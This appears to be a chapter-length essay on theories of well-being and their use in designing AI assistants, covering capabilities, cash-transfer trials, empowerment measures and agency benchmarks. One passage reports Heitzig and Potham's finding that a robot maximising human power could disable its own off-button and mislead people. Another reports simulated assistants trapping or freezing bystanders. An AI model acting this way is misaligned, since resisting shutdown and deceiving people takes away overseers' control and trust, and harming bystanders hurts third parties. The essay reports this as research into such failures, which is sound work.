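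Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. They would have no reason to ask for more churches or football pitches, since they might care about neither. But they would want liberty and income, which would help them with whatever they did care about. People with very different values all want to be able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life, which London and Heidari call a higher-order interest.

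In a 1981 essay on equality of resources, Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's goods by auction. They all bid with the same number of clamshells, and the auction ends when nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin did not think people with expensive tastes should get extra shells, so someone who enjoys only fine claret starts with as many as someone who is happy with beer. A government that tried to make everyone equally happy would instead have to give the claret drinker more.

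### Equal incomes and unequal lives

Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, that Rawls looked at the goods people have and overlooked what those goods do for them. Suppose that Maya and Daniel each have £300 a month left after rent, food and bills. Daniel visits friends by bus at £4 for a return trip, so he could go out every day of a thirty-day month and still have £180. Maya spends £100 a month maintaining her wheelchair. Her local buses have no ramps, so each outing costs her £25 in taxis and she can afford only eight a month.

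Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or seeing friends, functionings. A capability is a real freedom to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people who are not eating, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food. Their functioning is the same, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to be well fed.

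"Conversion factors" determine how much a person can do with a resource. They can be personal, such as health or literacy, social, such as laws and customs, or environmental, such as climate and distance. A bicycle is more use in the Netherlands than in a desert. London and Heidari write the relationship as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for a person's resources, c for their own characteristics, s for the conditions of their society, f for a way of using the resources and b for the functionings that result. A person's freedom is the set of every b they could reach by choosing among the x and f open to them. Maya and Daniel have the same income, but a month of daily outings is in his set and not in hers.

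The formula can also be used to compare ways to help. Maya would need an extra £730 a month to have thirty outings and £180 to spare, as Daniel does. If the bus company fitted ramps, an extra £100 would be enough. London and Heidari say the choice between adding to someone's resources, improving their abilities and changing the society around them will always be an ethical one.

Rawls set serious disability aside because he wanted to settle the basic case of citizens with abilities in the normal range first. Dworkin asked how much disability insurance people with equal money would buy if they all faced the same risk, and proposed that taxes fund payments at about that level. Maya would get something under this scheme, but the amount would depend on what people would have insured against, and might not be enough to get her to her friends.

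Sen has always declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter. He thinks a society should settle the list by public discussion. Martha Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone, though Ratti and Graves note that the minimum is unclear.

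### Whether means are neutral between ends

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for all plans of life. Income and personal liberty are very useful to someone who wants to start a business or write novels. They are less useful to someone who thinks people can live well only in a close religious community, because one person's income can't buy shared customs or neighbours who follow them. In the same year, Adina Schwartz described a socialist who believes that more than a modest amount of wealth would make their life worse.

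Rawls had already pointed out that people don't have to accept more than they want. This is a fair answer for the ascetic, who can give his money away, but it does not help Nagel's believer. Rawls later accepted that even fair institutions make some ways of life harder to sustain, and claimed only that they should not aim to do so. An assistant that specialised in saving individuals time and money would similarly favour some ways of life over others. The believer might get more from help organising a shared meal than from a free hour.

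Capabilities are no more neutral, because someone has to decide which ones matter. Ratti and Graves point out that being able to become a hitman is also a capability, and expanding it would not help anyone to flourish. Nussbaum selects hers by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, which is an ethical judgement. She defends her list by arguing that it protects only opportunities, so an ascetic with enough food can still fast. She also hopes that people of different faiths and philosophies will accept the list for political purposes, each for their own reasons. Supporters of all five mainstream theories could probably accept health, affiliation and play, which are close to three of Taylor's markers, but a hedonist who dislikes animals might question why the list includes other species.

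Hedonists object that means are worth only the feelings they lead to. If Ruth spends her extra hour worrying, the hour has harmed her. A hedonist can still support giving people money and time if people generally feel better as a result.

Good feelings can also be a means. *Well-Being as a Primary Good* (Wren-Lewis 2013) proposes adding psychological well-being, such as life satisfaction and good moods, to the primary goods that a state should provide. Depression makes it harder to study, keep friends or pray. On this view, a government can pay for treatment without deciding whether pleasure is good in itself. It would have less reason to improve the moods of people who already feel well enough to pursue their aims.

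Hersch objects that Wren-Lewis's account does not cover well-being as a whole. A health minister may not need one that does, but a prime minister who divides a budget between health, education and defence has to compare their effects on people's lives overall. Hersch adds that this is no criticism of Wren-Lewis if he never meant to offer a complete account. The objection matters more when Ruth's assistant plans all her free time, which requires the same kind of comparison, than when it only helps her sleep better. For that, it can treat sleep and good spirits as things she needs for whatever else she does.

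### What three years of extra money did

Two recent trials tested which measures of well-being improve when people have more money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) studied low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) studied people of the same ages in Germany who lived alone on below-average incomes. In both trials, recipients could spend the money however they liked.

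| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000, on $50 a month | 1,580, with small rewards for answering surveys |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Mental health | Better in the first year only | Better by 0.31 standard deviations |
| Life satisfaction | No lasting gain | Better by 0.43 standard deviations |

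In the American trial, several measures of well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress and having enough to eat. Any gain in mental health, averaged over the three years, was close to zero, at most 0.028 standard deviations.

In Germany, evaluative and eudaimonic measures both improved, as did mood and stress. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in life satisfaction would put the average recipient above about two thirds of the comparison group. Sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations. An index combining mental health, purpose and life satisfaction was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the payments and still 0.36 higher eighteen months after they stopped.

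Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German recipients benefited more because they lived alone and had full control of the money, while the American payments went to households averaging about three people. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have helped. In exploratory analyses, they found that recipients saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. However, the estimates are less precise than the American ones because there were only 107 recipients, and all the participants had volunteered for a widely publicised basic income experiment.

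Vivalt, in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, thinks the American recipients may have got used to having more money, but stresses that other explanations are possible. They may have felt disappointed that the money did not change more, or met unexpected costs after moving house or buying a car. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic. If adaptation were the whole explanation, the German gains should have faded too, but only the gain in satisfaction with income clearly did.

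Whether the American payments did people good depends partly on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would see a brief improvement and little else. A desire theorist could reply that people wanted the money, and Vivalt notes that nobody turned it down. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week, and that leisure increased more than any other use of time. They consider greater choice one of the main benefits of such a programme. OpenResearch, which ran the research, says in its overview of the trial, *Unconditional Cash Study*, that recipients were 14 per cent more likely to report education or job training in the final year, but Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the number who gained degrees.

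Spare resources can also be most valuable in bad times, which surveys in ordinary years would miss. *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), a review by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, describes a programme in Uganda that made one-off grants to young people. Recipients earned more than others for up to four years, but most of the difference had disappeared after nine. Twelve years after the grants, during the COVID-19 crisis, male recipients were better able to keep their jobs and income.

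### What an assistant could supply

Assistants can seldom give people money, but they can find them a cheaper energy tariff or a benefit they did not know they could claim. They can also save people time by filling in forms, explain a medical test or a tenancy agreement, teach a language, and help someone appeal against a decision if they find official letters difficult. Sometimes these kinds of help conflict. If Ruth's assistant wrote all her messages in Italian, she could talk to more people right away but would learn less Italian.

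The problem of trade-off weights arises here too, since the assistant may have to choose between saving Ruth two hours and saving her £30. But it is easier to solve, because the assistant can let her pick, and if she picks the money she may be able to buy some of the time back.

London and Heidari try to define when this kind of help is a real benefit. They consider a benefit weak if it lets someone do something new but makes no difference to their basic capabilities or plans. For many people, a voice-controlled music speaker provides only a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit improves a person's basic capabilities, especially by raising one above the minimum, or helps them achieve the goals that make up their idea of a good life.

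London and Heidari define the second kind by scoring each life a person could lead separately on each of that person's goals. A life is among the best if no other available life is better for one goal and at least as good for the rest. If Ruth's goals are learning Italian and friendship, an Italian class near her friend's house could be better for one goal and no worse for the other, so finding it would be a meaningful benefit. This comparison doesn't require weighing the goals against each other, but it usually leaves several best lives for her to choose from. London and Heidari also reject merely counting options, because many new options are trivial. Their account therefore differs from empowerment, a machine-learning measure of how much a person can influence their future situation.

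They set two conditions on how any system treats a person. First, if the person could live above the minimum on every basic capability before, the system must leave them able to do so. Second, for each of the person's best lives, it must leave them a life at least as good on every goal. An assistant for the ascetic would break the first condition if it left him unable to get enough food, and the second if it prevented him from fasting.

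This account also relies on a view of well-being. The goals that count are those the person would hold after informed and careful thought, so the account is close to an informed-desire theory with a guaranteed minimum added, and a hedonist would reject it. London and Heidari intend their model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, not as something for developers to turn into code that checks systems automatically. They also warn that people who rely on an assistant for something essential become vulnerable to its faults. If an assistant manages the shopping and meals of an older person with a failing memory, that person could lose their independence if it breaks down.

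### Advice that people can use

Advice is also a resource that some people can use more easily than others. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing AI tools for reproductive health, applies this idea by treating each tool as a resource and evaluating what it enables users to do, rather than how often they use it.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether language models take conversion factors into account. It contains 400 requests for help from fictional people in more than 80 regions, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. These people have rights or options on paper that they can't use, but they don't say so directly. In one case, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that overlooks the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

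All fifteen models scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving advice the person could follow, by an average of 0.81 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was smallest for GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. That model also had the highest average score for how safe its advice was to follow, at only 3.08. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because a point for understanding may be easier to earn than a point for usable advice. Another AI model did the scoring, though its scores on a sample of answers agreed closely with those of people from the regions.

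Maya could have the same problem with an assistant that recommended a free art class across town, because the taxi there would cost her £25. The assistant would help her more if it asked how she gets around, or found a class she could reach in her wheelchair.

Some users will also want help with ends. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people go to doctors and lawyers for their judgement, not just to have instructions followed. If Ruth asks whether to give up Italian, an assistant that supplies only means can tell her how long fluency usually takes and find her a better teacher. It would need some view of what is good for her before it could say whether Italian is worth her Tuesday evenings.

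## Increasing a person's control and keeping their options open

An assistant can also help Ruth without judging whether Italian is worth her Tuesday evenings. It can make sure that she can carry out whatever she decides and change her mind later. Like money and free time, this control is useful for almost any life plan. Machine learning researchers have tried to express it as a number that an AI system can increase.

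### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of control that they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that could flow from a person's actions to their later situation. If s is the person's present situation, A their next few actions and S′ their situation afterwards, their empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

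I stands for mutual information, which is how much you learn about the situation that follows from knowing the actions. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what a person could do, not on what they are likely to do. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because two yes-or-no questions can identify any one of the four. If an assistant unlocks a door and brings the number of rooms to eight, the person has 3 bits. Each doubling adds one bit, so four extra rooms would add only about 0.06 bits for someone who could already reach a hundred.

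Chance reduces empowerment. If a lift with two buttons goes to the chosen floor 90 per cent of the time and to the other floor otherwise, the passenger has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the lift always obeyed the buttons. If the lift ignored the buttons, the passenger would have 0 bits, even if they visited both floors equally often. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add in their introduction, *Empowerment*, that only influence a person can perceive counts. A switch that lights a lamp in a building Ruth never sees gives her no empowerment.

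### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help. Developers can skip this step by rewarding the assistant for actions that raise its estimate of the person's empowerment. In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020), a robot can open doors for someone. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal might open only one door, which would be the wrong one if its model of the person was mistaken. A robot rewarded for empowerment opens whichever doors let the person reach more places. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues used a measure that is easier to compute, the variety of places where the person would end up if they moved at random. They tested the method with real people and report that it could not outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

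In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum in the formula with the information that flows when a person acts as they normally would. A system can learn this quantity, called "effective empowerment", from experience. Their assistants helped simulated partners in the cooking game Overcooked and in a grid full of obstacles.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to writing computer code. A programmer typing routine code has little influence on the result, because anyone could predict what comes next. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. To train one, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the code that followed, for continuations of different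 lengths. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version that could write up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
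| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Based on these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so most people preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, training for empowerment raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with ordinary training on the same programs. All the problems were short competition puzzles, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger projects.

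The same approach could suit Ruth's grocery order. An assistant could add the usual milk and bread and leave Sunday's lunch to her. But predictable things can still be important. Anyone could predict most of a birthday message from Ruth to her friend, and the friend would still rather Ruth had written it.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Klyubin's formula does not mention goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates the probability V that they would reach it if they tried. The person's power is then

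W = log₂ (V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₖ²)

Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone with four possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of reaching whichever one they pursue scores log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals people can rely on reaching.

The assistant can also allow for human error in its estimates, which limits how many options it should offer. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. The table compares the two measures for menus of different lengths.

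| Options | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of picking the intended option | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 1.17 |
| 8 | 3 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 16 | 4 | 38% | 1.17 |
| 32 | 5 | 23% | 0.70 |

Empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, while the other measure peaks at eight options, and at 32 options it has fallen back to its value for two. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, uses the same reasoning to work out when an assistant should ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, one request for confirmation raises the chance of the right action from 90 to about 99 per cent. Further requests add little and cause delay.

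Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 measure in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The 2026 paper derives the measure from explicit axioms but reports no new experiments.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that increasing their measure of human power could give a robot some unwelcome incentives. A robot that expects to be useful has a reason to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what people can do. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help people coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find further faults, and recommend increasing the measure only moderately,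 in case it leaves out some important aspect of power.

### Keeping options open as a limit on side effects

Designers can also give an assistant some other task and penalise it for closing off options along the way. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one such method, attainable utility preservation, in 2020. The system has a set of goals besides its task. Before acting, it estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing, and reduces the action's reward in proportion to the change.

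Suppose Ruth asks a household robot to clear out a cupboard that contains her old Italian books. Throwing them away would score 10 for tidiness, and boxing them up would score 8. One of the robot's extra goals is to set up an Italian lesson. If throwing the books away cut its chance of setting up the lesson from 0.9 to 0.4, and the penalty was ten times the change in that chance, the score for throwing them away would fall from 10 to 5, below the 8 for boxing them up. The robot would box the books up without having to assess whether Ruth should study Italian.

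Victoria Krakovna and colleagues suggested in the same year that designers reward a system for remaining able to do tasks it might be given in future. They noticed that this could lead it to interfere with other people. A kitchen robot would have a reason to stop Ruth eating a cake, because it might later be asked to serve that cake. Their solution is to compare the robot's actions with a default, such as doing nothing, and give no credit for keeping a task possible if it would have become impossible under the default.

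Heitzig and Potham object that these methods measure what the AI system could still do rather than what people could do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues make the related point in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) that a situation can remain reachable after a person has lost control over whether they reach it. Maya, who uses a wheelchair, could still visit her friends if an assistant decided when to book her taxis, but the visits would no longer be up to her.

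### Cereals, careers and promises

Counting options gives trivial ones the same weight as important ones. A choice among eight breakfast cereals is worth 3 bits, while a choice between two careers is worth only 1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant could keep increasing someone's empowerment while leaving them unable to reach any of their goals.

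In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant gives them seven switches that don't affect any goal. They can flip one switch or none with each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would provide the switches because they allow more histories.

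Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that information measures can miss mislabelled controls. If someone swapped the two buttons in the lift, the passenger's empowerment would stay the same, though anyone who trusted the labels would usually arrive at the wrong floor. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids both problems because it depends on whether people would reach the goals they pursue. But it still ranks the cereals above the careers, because one of its axioms is that all possible goals count equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could give more weight to goals the person probably has. That would help with the cereals, but it would bring back the guessing that this approach was meant to avoid and move the measure closer to desire theory.

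Commitments are a harder case because they close off options but can still be good for someone on every mainstream theory. If Ruth promises to have lunch with her friend every Sunday this year, she gives up whatever else she might have done on those days, and a marriage closes off far more. A hedonist can point to the company and the relief of having settled the matter. A desire theorist can say that many people want to be bound to someone, not just to have the option of staying. An objective-list theorist can say that a close relationship may partly consist in no longer treating the other person as one option among several.

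A measure that looked further ahead would capture some of this value. Paying for a whole term of lessons makes it harder for Ruth to drop Italian a third time, and by next year she could be able to talk to people all over Italy. Promises also give other people control. Ruth's friend can turn down other invitations and book a table because she knows Ruth will come. Heitzig and Potham find that people can also plan better when the robot has committed to respond to their orders in a known way. But even a long-sighted measure would count a vow as good only for the options it eventually opens, and many people don't marry to gain options.

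An assistant can allow for this by treating options it closes differently from options people close themselves. It should ask before throwing away Ruth's Italian books. If she decides to give them away, it might mention that the edition is out of print, but has no reason to talk her out of it.

Options can be a burden even when nobody has to give them up. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers shown 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers shown six. Later experiments gave mixed results, and a 2010 review by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect close to zero. Too much choice is evidently a problem only for some people in some situations, so an assistant would do better to ask Ruth how many recipes she wants to see than to assume that showing her fewer is kinder.

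### When one person's control costs another's

Personal assistants often work in places that other people share. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep the manager's week flexible by booking all the best meeting rooms, leaving colleagues with the worse ones. Yang and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict on 400 small grids, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

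Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. In some cases the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of the goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49 to 96 per cent of the grids. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns and did so whenever the bystander might get in the user's way.

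Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of both people. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 grids where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and it is not obvious how much weight each person should get.

Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power. In their 2025 version, if two people each have a choice between two options, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's choice. But by their formula, if two other people each went from two options to more than four, their combined gains would outweigh one person's loss of their only choice. A single setting controls the strength of this protection, and designers would have to raise it from 1 to about 20 to protect one person against gains to a million others.

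### Whether control is good in itself

Hedonists value control only for its effects on how people feel. Those effects can be large. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the harm that can come from situations where nothing a person does makes a difference. It also cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration. But a hedonist would remove an option that brought Ruth nothing but worry. Life-satisfaction theorists would similarly value control only if it led people to judge their lives more favourably.

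Desire theorists value control because it helps people get what they want. They can also count it as good in itself for anyone who wants it for its own sake. Many people may want it in this way, given how much weight Benjamin and colleagues' respondents put on freedom. Some objective-list theorists include autonomy on their lists, but Fletcher does not. Aristotelians value the exercise of practical reason, which a person can do as well with a few options as with many.

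Even theorists who list autonomy as a part of well-being usually mean that people should run their own lives, not that they should have as many options as possible. If the ascetic chose his way of life freely, he may be as autonomous as anyone, and an assistant that filled his cupboards to give him more choice would have misunderstood him. None of the five mainstream theories implies that being able to reach more situations is good in itself. Control can be a cause of well-being under all five, but only when more of it helps the person live better.

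### Whether language models support people's agency

Nobody can count every situation a conversation makes reachable, so chatbot researchers look for particular behaviours instead. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. It tested 25 models from 2025 and earlier on six behaviours, using 500 messages for each behaviour that a language model wrote in the voice of imaginary users. Another model scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

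| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or other benefits | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
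| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out information the model needs | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent.

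Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The scoring model agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people did, though people often disagreed with each other. People who hold different theories of well-being could also dispute some of the standards. A hedonist might see no harm in a chatbot that agrees to be a lonely person's companion. A desire theorist might object that someone who is exhausted by a decision and asks a model to make it is still using their agency. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that definitions of agency are contentious and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

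*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a narrower standard to real conversations. It defines disempowerment mainly by whether people act on their own values, and it does not count every loss of a skill.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 per cent of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9 per cent. They did worse on learning, at 45.9 and 16.3 per cent, often because they did a student's work instead of helping the student do it. Reviewers judged that the imaginary users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent of a sample of conversations, so failures may be less common in ordinary use.

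Developers can also train for these behaviours directly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates several replies and picks the one that scores best on a formula, which rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalises coercion and encouraging dependence. The system scored 0.25 higher than ordinary training on examples and 0.07 higher than training on people's preferences, and its replies were about as supportive.

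In one of the conversations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe, a user is deciding between two jobs and the model begins by recommending one. Klyubin's measure would show no loss if the user could still take either job, but the user might stop thinking about the decision once they had an answer. An assistant could first ask the user what they would miss about each job, and then give its own opinion if they still wanted it.

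## Preventing clear harms instead of promoting contested goods

People who can't agree whether Ruth should study Italian or see more of her friend would probably agree that she should not be in severe pain. A designer could therefore have an assistant first prevent what nearly everyone thinks is bad for a person, such as severe pain, illness, isolation, coercion and the loss of abilities they rely on. It would leave the pursuit of good things to the person.

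In *Utopia and Violence*, Karl Popper advised political reformers to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead of working towards an ideal society. He argued that science can't settle which ideal is right, so people who try to build one have to win over or crush everyone who prefers another. He thought evils were easier to discuss because people suffer from them now and can describe them to those who don't. He would leave happiness to "our private endeavours".

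Popper also gave a moral argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He thought that someone who is suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. He warned that people who try to make others happy tend to impose their own "higher" values on them.

Popper was mainly concerned with governments. Someone who asks an assistant to teach them Italian is making the kind of private effort he wanted to protect, so his argument gives the assistant no reason to refuse, though it is a reason not to choose the goal for them.

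### Whether people agree more about what is bad

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, attacked Popper's view but granted that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later gave the example that Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than the simple game of push-pin, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, points out that neither brother cited any evidence for the general claim. Some evidence even suggests that people are often less aware of their bad moods than of their good ones.

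The toothache example is also a little unfair, because it compares a serious evil with minor goods. Bentham and Mill would presumably have agreed that having close friends is better than having none, and people disagree about minor evils such as boredom or an untidy house. People may agree about toothache because it is severe, rather than because evils are easier to agree on than goods.

In survey data from Margolis and colleagues, people with depressive tendencies scored lower on all five types of well-being measured. The depression scores came from a personality questionnaire, not from diagnoses. This result is consistent with the premise, but a correlation describes the whole range of scores, so it doesn't show that the five measures agree more about people who are badly off than about people who are well off. People who described themselves as energetic also scored higher on all five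 measures, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.68, and eudaimonia was slightly more strongly related to energy than to depression.

### What each theory counts as bad

Philosophers have written much less about what is bad for people than about what is good for them. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Kagan (2014) argues that it is far from obvious how to extend even familiar theories of well-being to cover what is bad for us. One difficulty is telling something bad from the absence of something good. Woodard imagines Ash, who loves chocolate but one day can't taste it. Ash misses a pleasure, but this isn't bad for him in the way that getting sick from the chocolate would be. For Woodard, something is bad in itself for a person if their life would go better with something neutral in its place.

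Hedonists have the simplest account, which is that pain is bad. But Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, notes that nausea, dizziness and an itch one can't scratch are usually unpleasant without being painful. Hedonists can accommodate these cases by counting all unpleasant experiences as bad.

Desire theorists usually say that frustrated desires are bad. Kagan objects that someone who doesn't get what they want has only missed an improvement. Heathwood replies by comparing two cloudy days. On the first, you don't care about the weather, so the clouds are neutral for you. On the second, you want sunshine. If the second day is worse for you than the first, it must contain something bad and not merely lack something good. Heathwood still tentatively prefers the view that the bad thing is instead getting what one is averse to.

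Before deciding what to prevent, a designer would have to choose between the view that frustrated desires are bad in themselves and the view that only aversions count. Suppose Ruth wants to speak Italian and can't. On the first view, this is already a harm, and everyone suffers a great many such harms. On the second, it is a harm only if she is averse to being unable to speak Italian, as most people are averse to nausea.

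On a related theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils their goals. Critics doubt that this theory can explain why pain and nausea are bad in themselves, but *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* (Tiberius and DeYoung, 2022) argues that a version informed by psychology can.

Objective-list theorists have to find an opposite for every good on their lists. For knowledge, false belief is a better candidate than ignorance. Heathwood points out that even the most learned person is ignorant of infinitely many truths, so if ignorance were bad, every life would absurdly be infinitely bad. Some list theorists think that even false beliefs, failed projects and unhealthy relationships are not bad in themselves, but only cause bad things or get in the way of good ones.

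Supporters of each theory can therefore give some account of what is bad, but they come closest to agreeing about suffering. They can often agree, for different reasons, to prevent other harms, just as they can agree on Taylor's markers.

| Harm | Who can count it as bad in itself | Why others would usually want to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | Hedonists, many list-makers, and desire theorists if the person is averse to it | It makes people dissatisfied and interferes with almost everything else they do |
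| Illness | Some list-makers who value health | It causes suffering and keeps people from their aims |
| Isolation | List-makers who think it worse than merely lacking friends | It makes many people lonely, and most people want company |
| Coercion | Some list-makers who value autonomy, and desire theorists if the person is averse to it | It frightens people and stops them pursuing their own plans |
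| Loss of competence | Some Aristotelians | It makes people dependent and puts goals out of reach |

The case against isolation clearly doesn't apply to an ascetic who lives alone by choice and doesn't want company. Few people would be exceptions to the case against severe pain.

### Grief, training, danger, treatment and death

To call something a harm, one has to say what it is worse than. It also matters whether the person has accepted it.

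A man whose wife has died is worse off than if she were alive, but an assistant can change only how he lives with the loss. A hedonist would think his grief bad and want it to ease. A desire theorist would ask whether he would take a pill that ended it tomorrow, which many people would refuse. An objective-list theorist might see the grief as part of having loved her. The 2025 chapter *Health and the Minimally Good Life* may help because it distinguishes being badly off from being ill, and treats deciding which conditions to medicalise as more important than defining disease exactly. An assistant could let him talk about his wife without trying to cheer him up, and suggest seeing a doctor if he stopped eating.

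Suppose Ruth takes up running and decides to train for a half-marathon. Her legs ache after most runs. Getting fit without pain would be better, but she can't do that, and she prefers the ache to giving up. She has not agreed to a stress fracture, so if she mentions a sharp pain in one foot, the assistant should tell her to stop running and get it checked.

A mountaineer accepts more serious risks. Without climbing, his life would be safer but would lack what he enjoys most. Comparing his planned route with a safer one is more useful than comparing it with not climbing, because he might happily change routes if he saw the avalanche forecast. He can't accept dangers he doesn't know about or risks on behalf of the friend roped to him.

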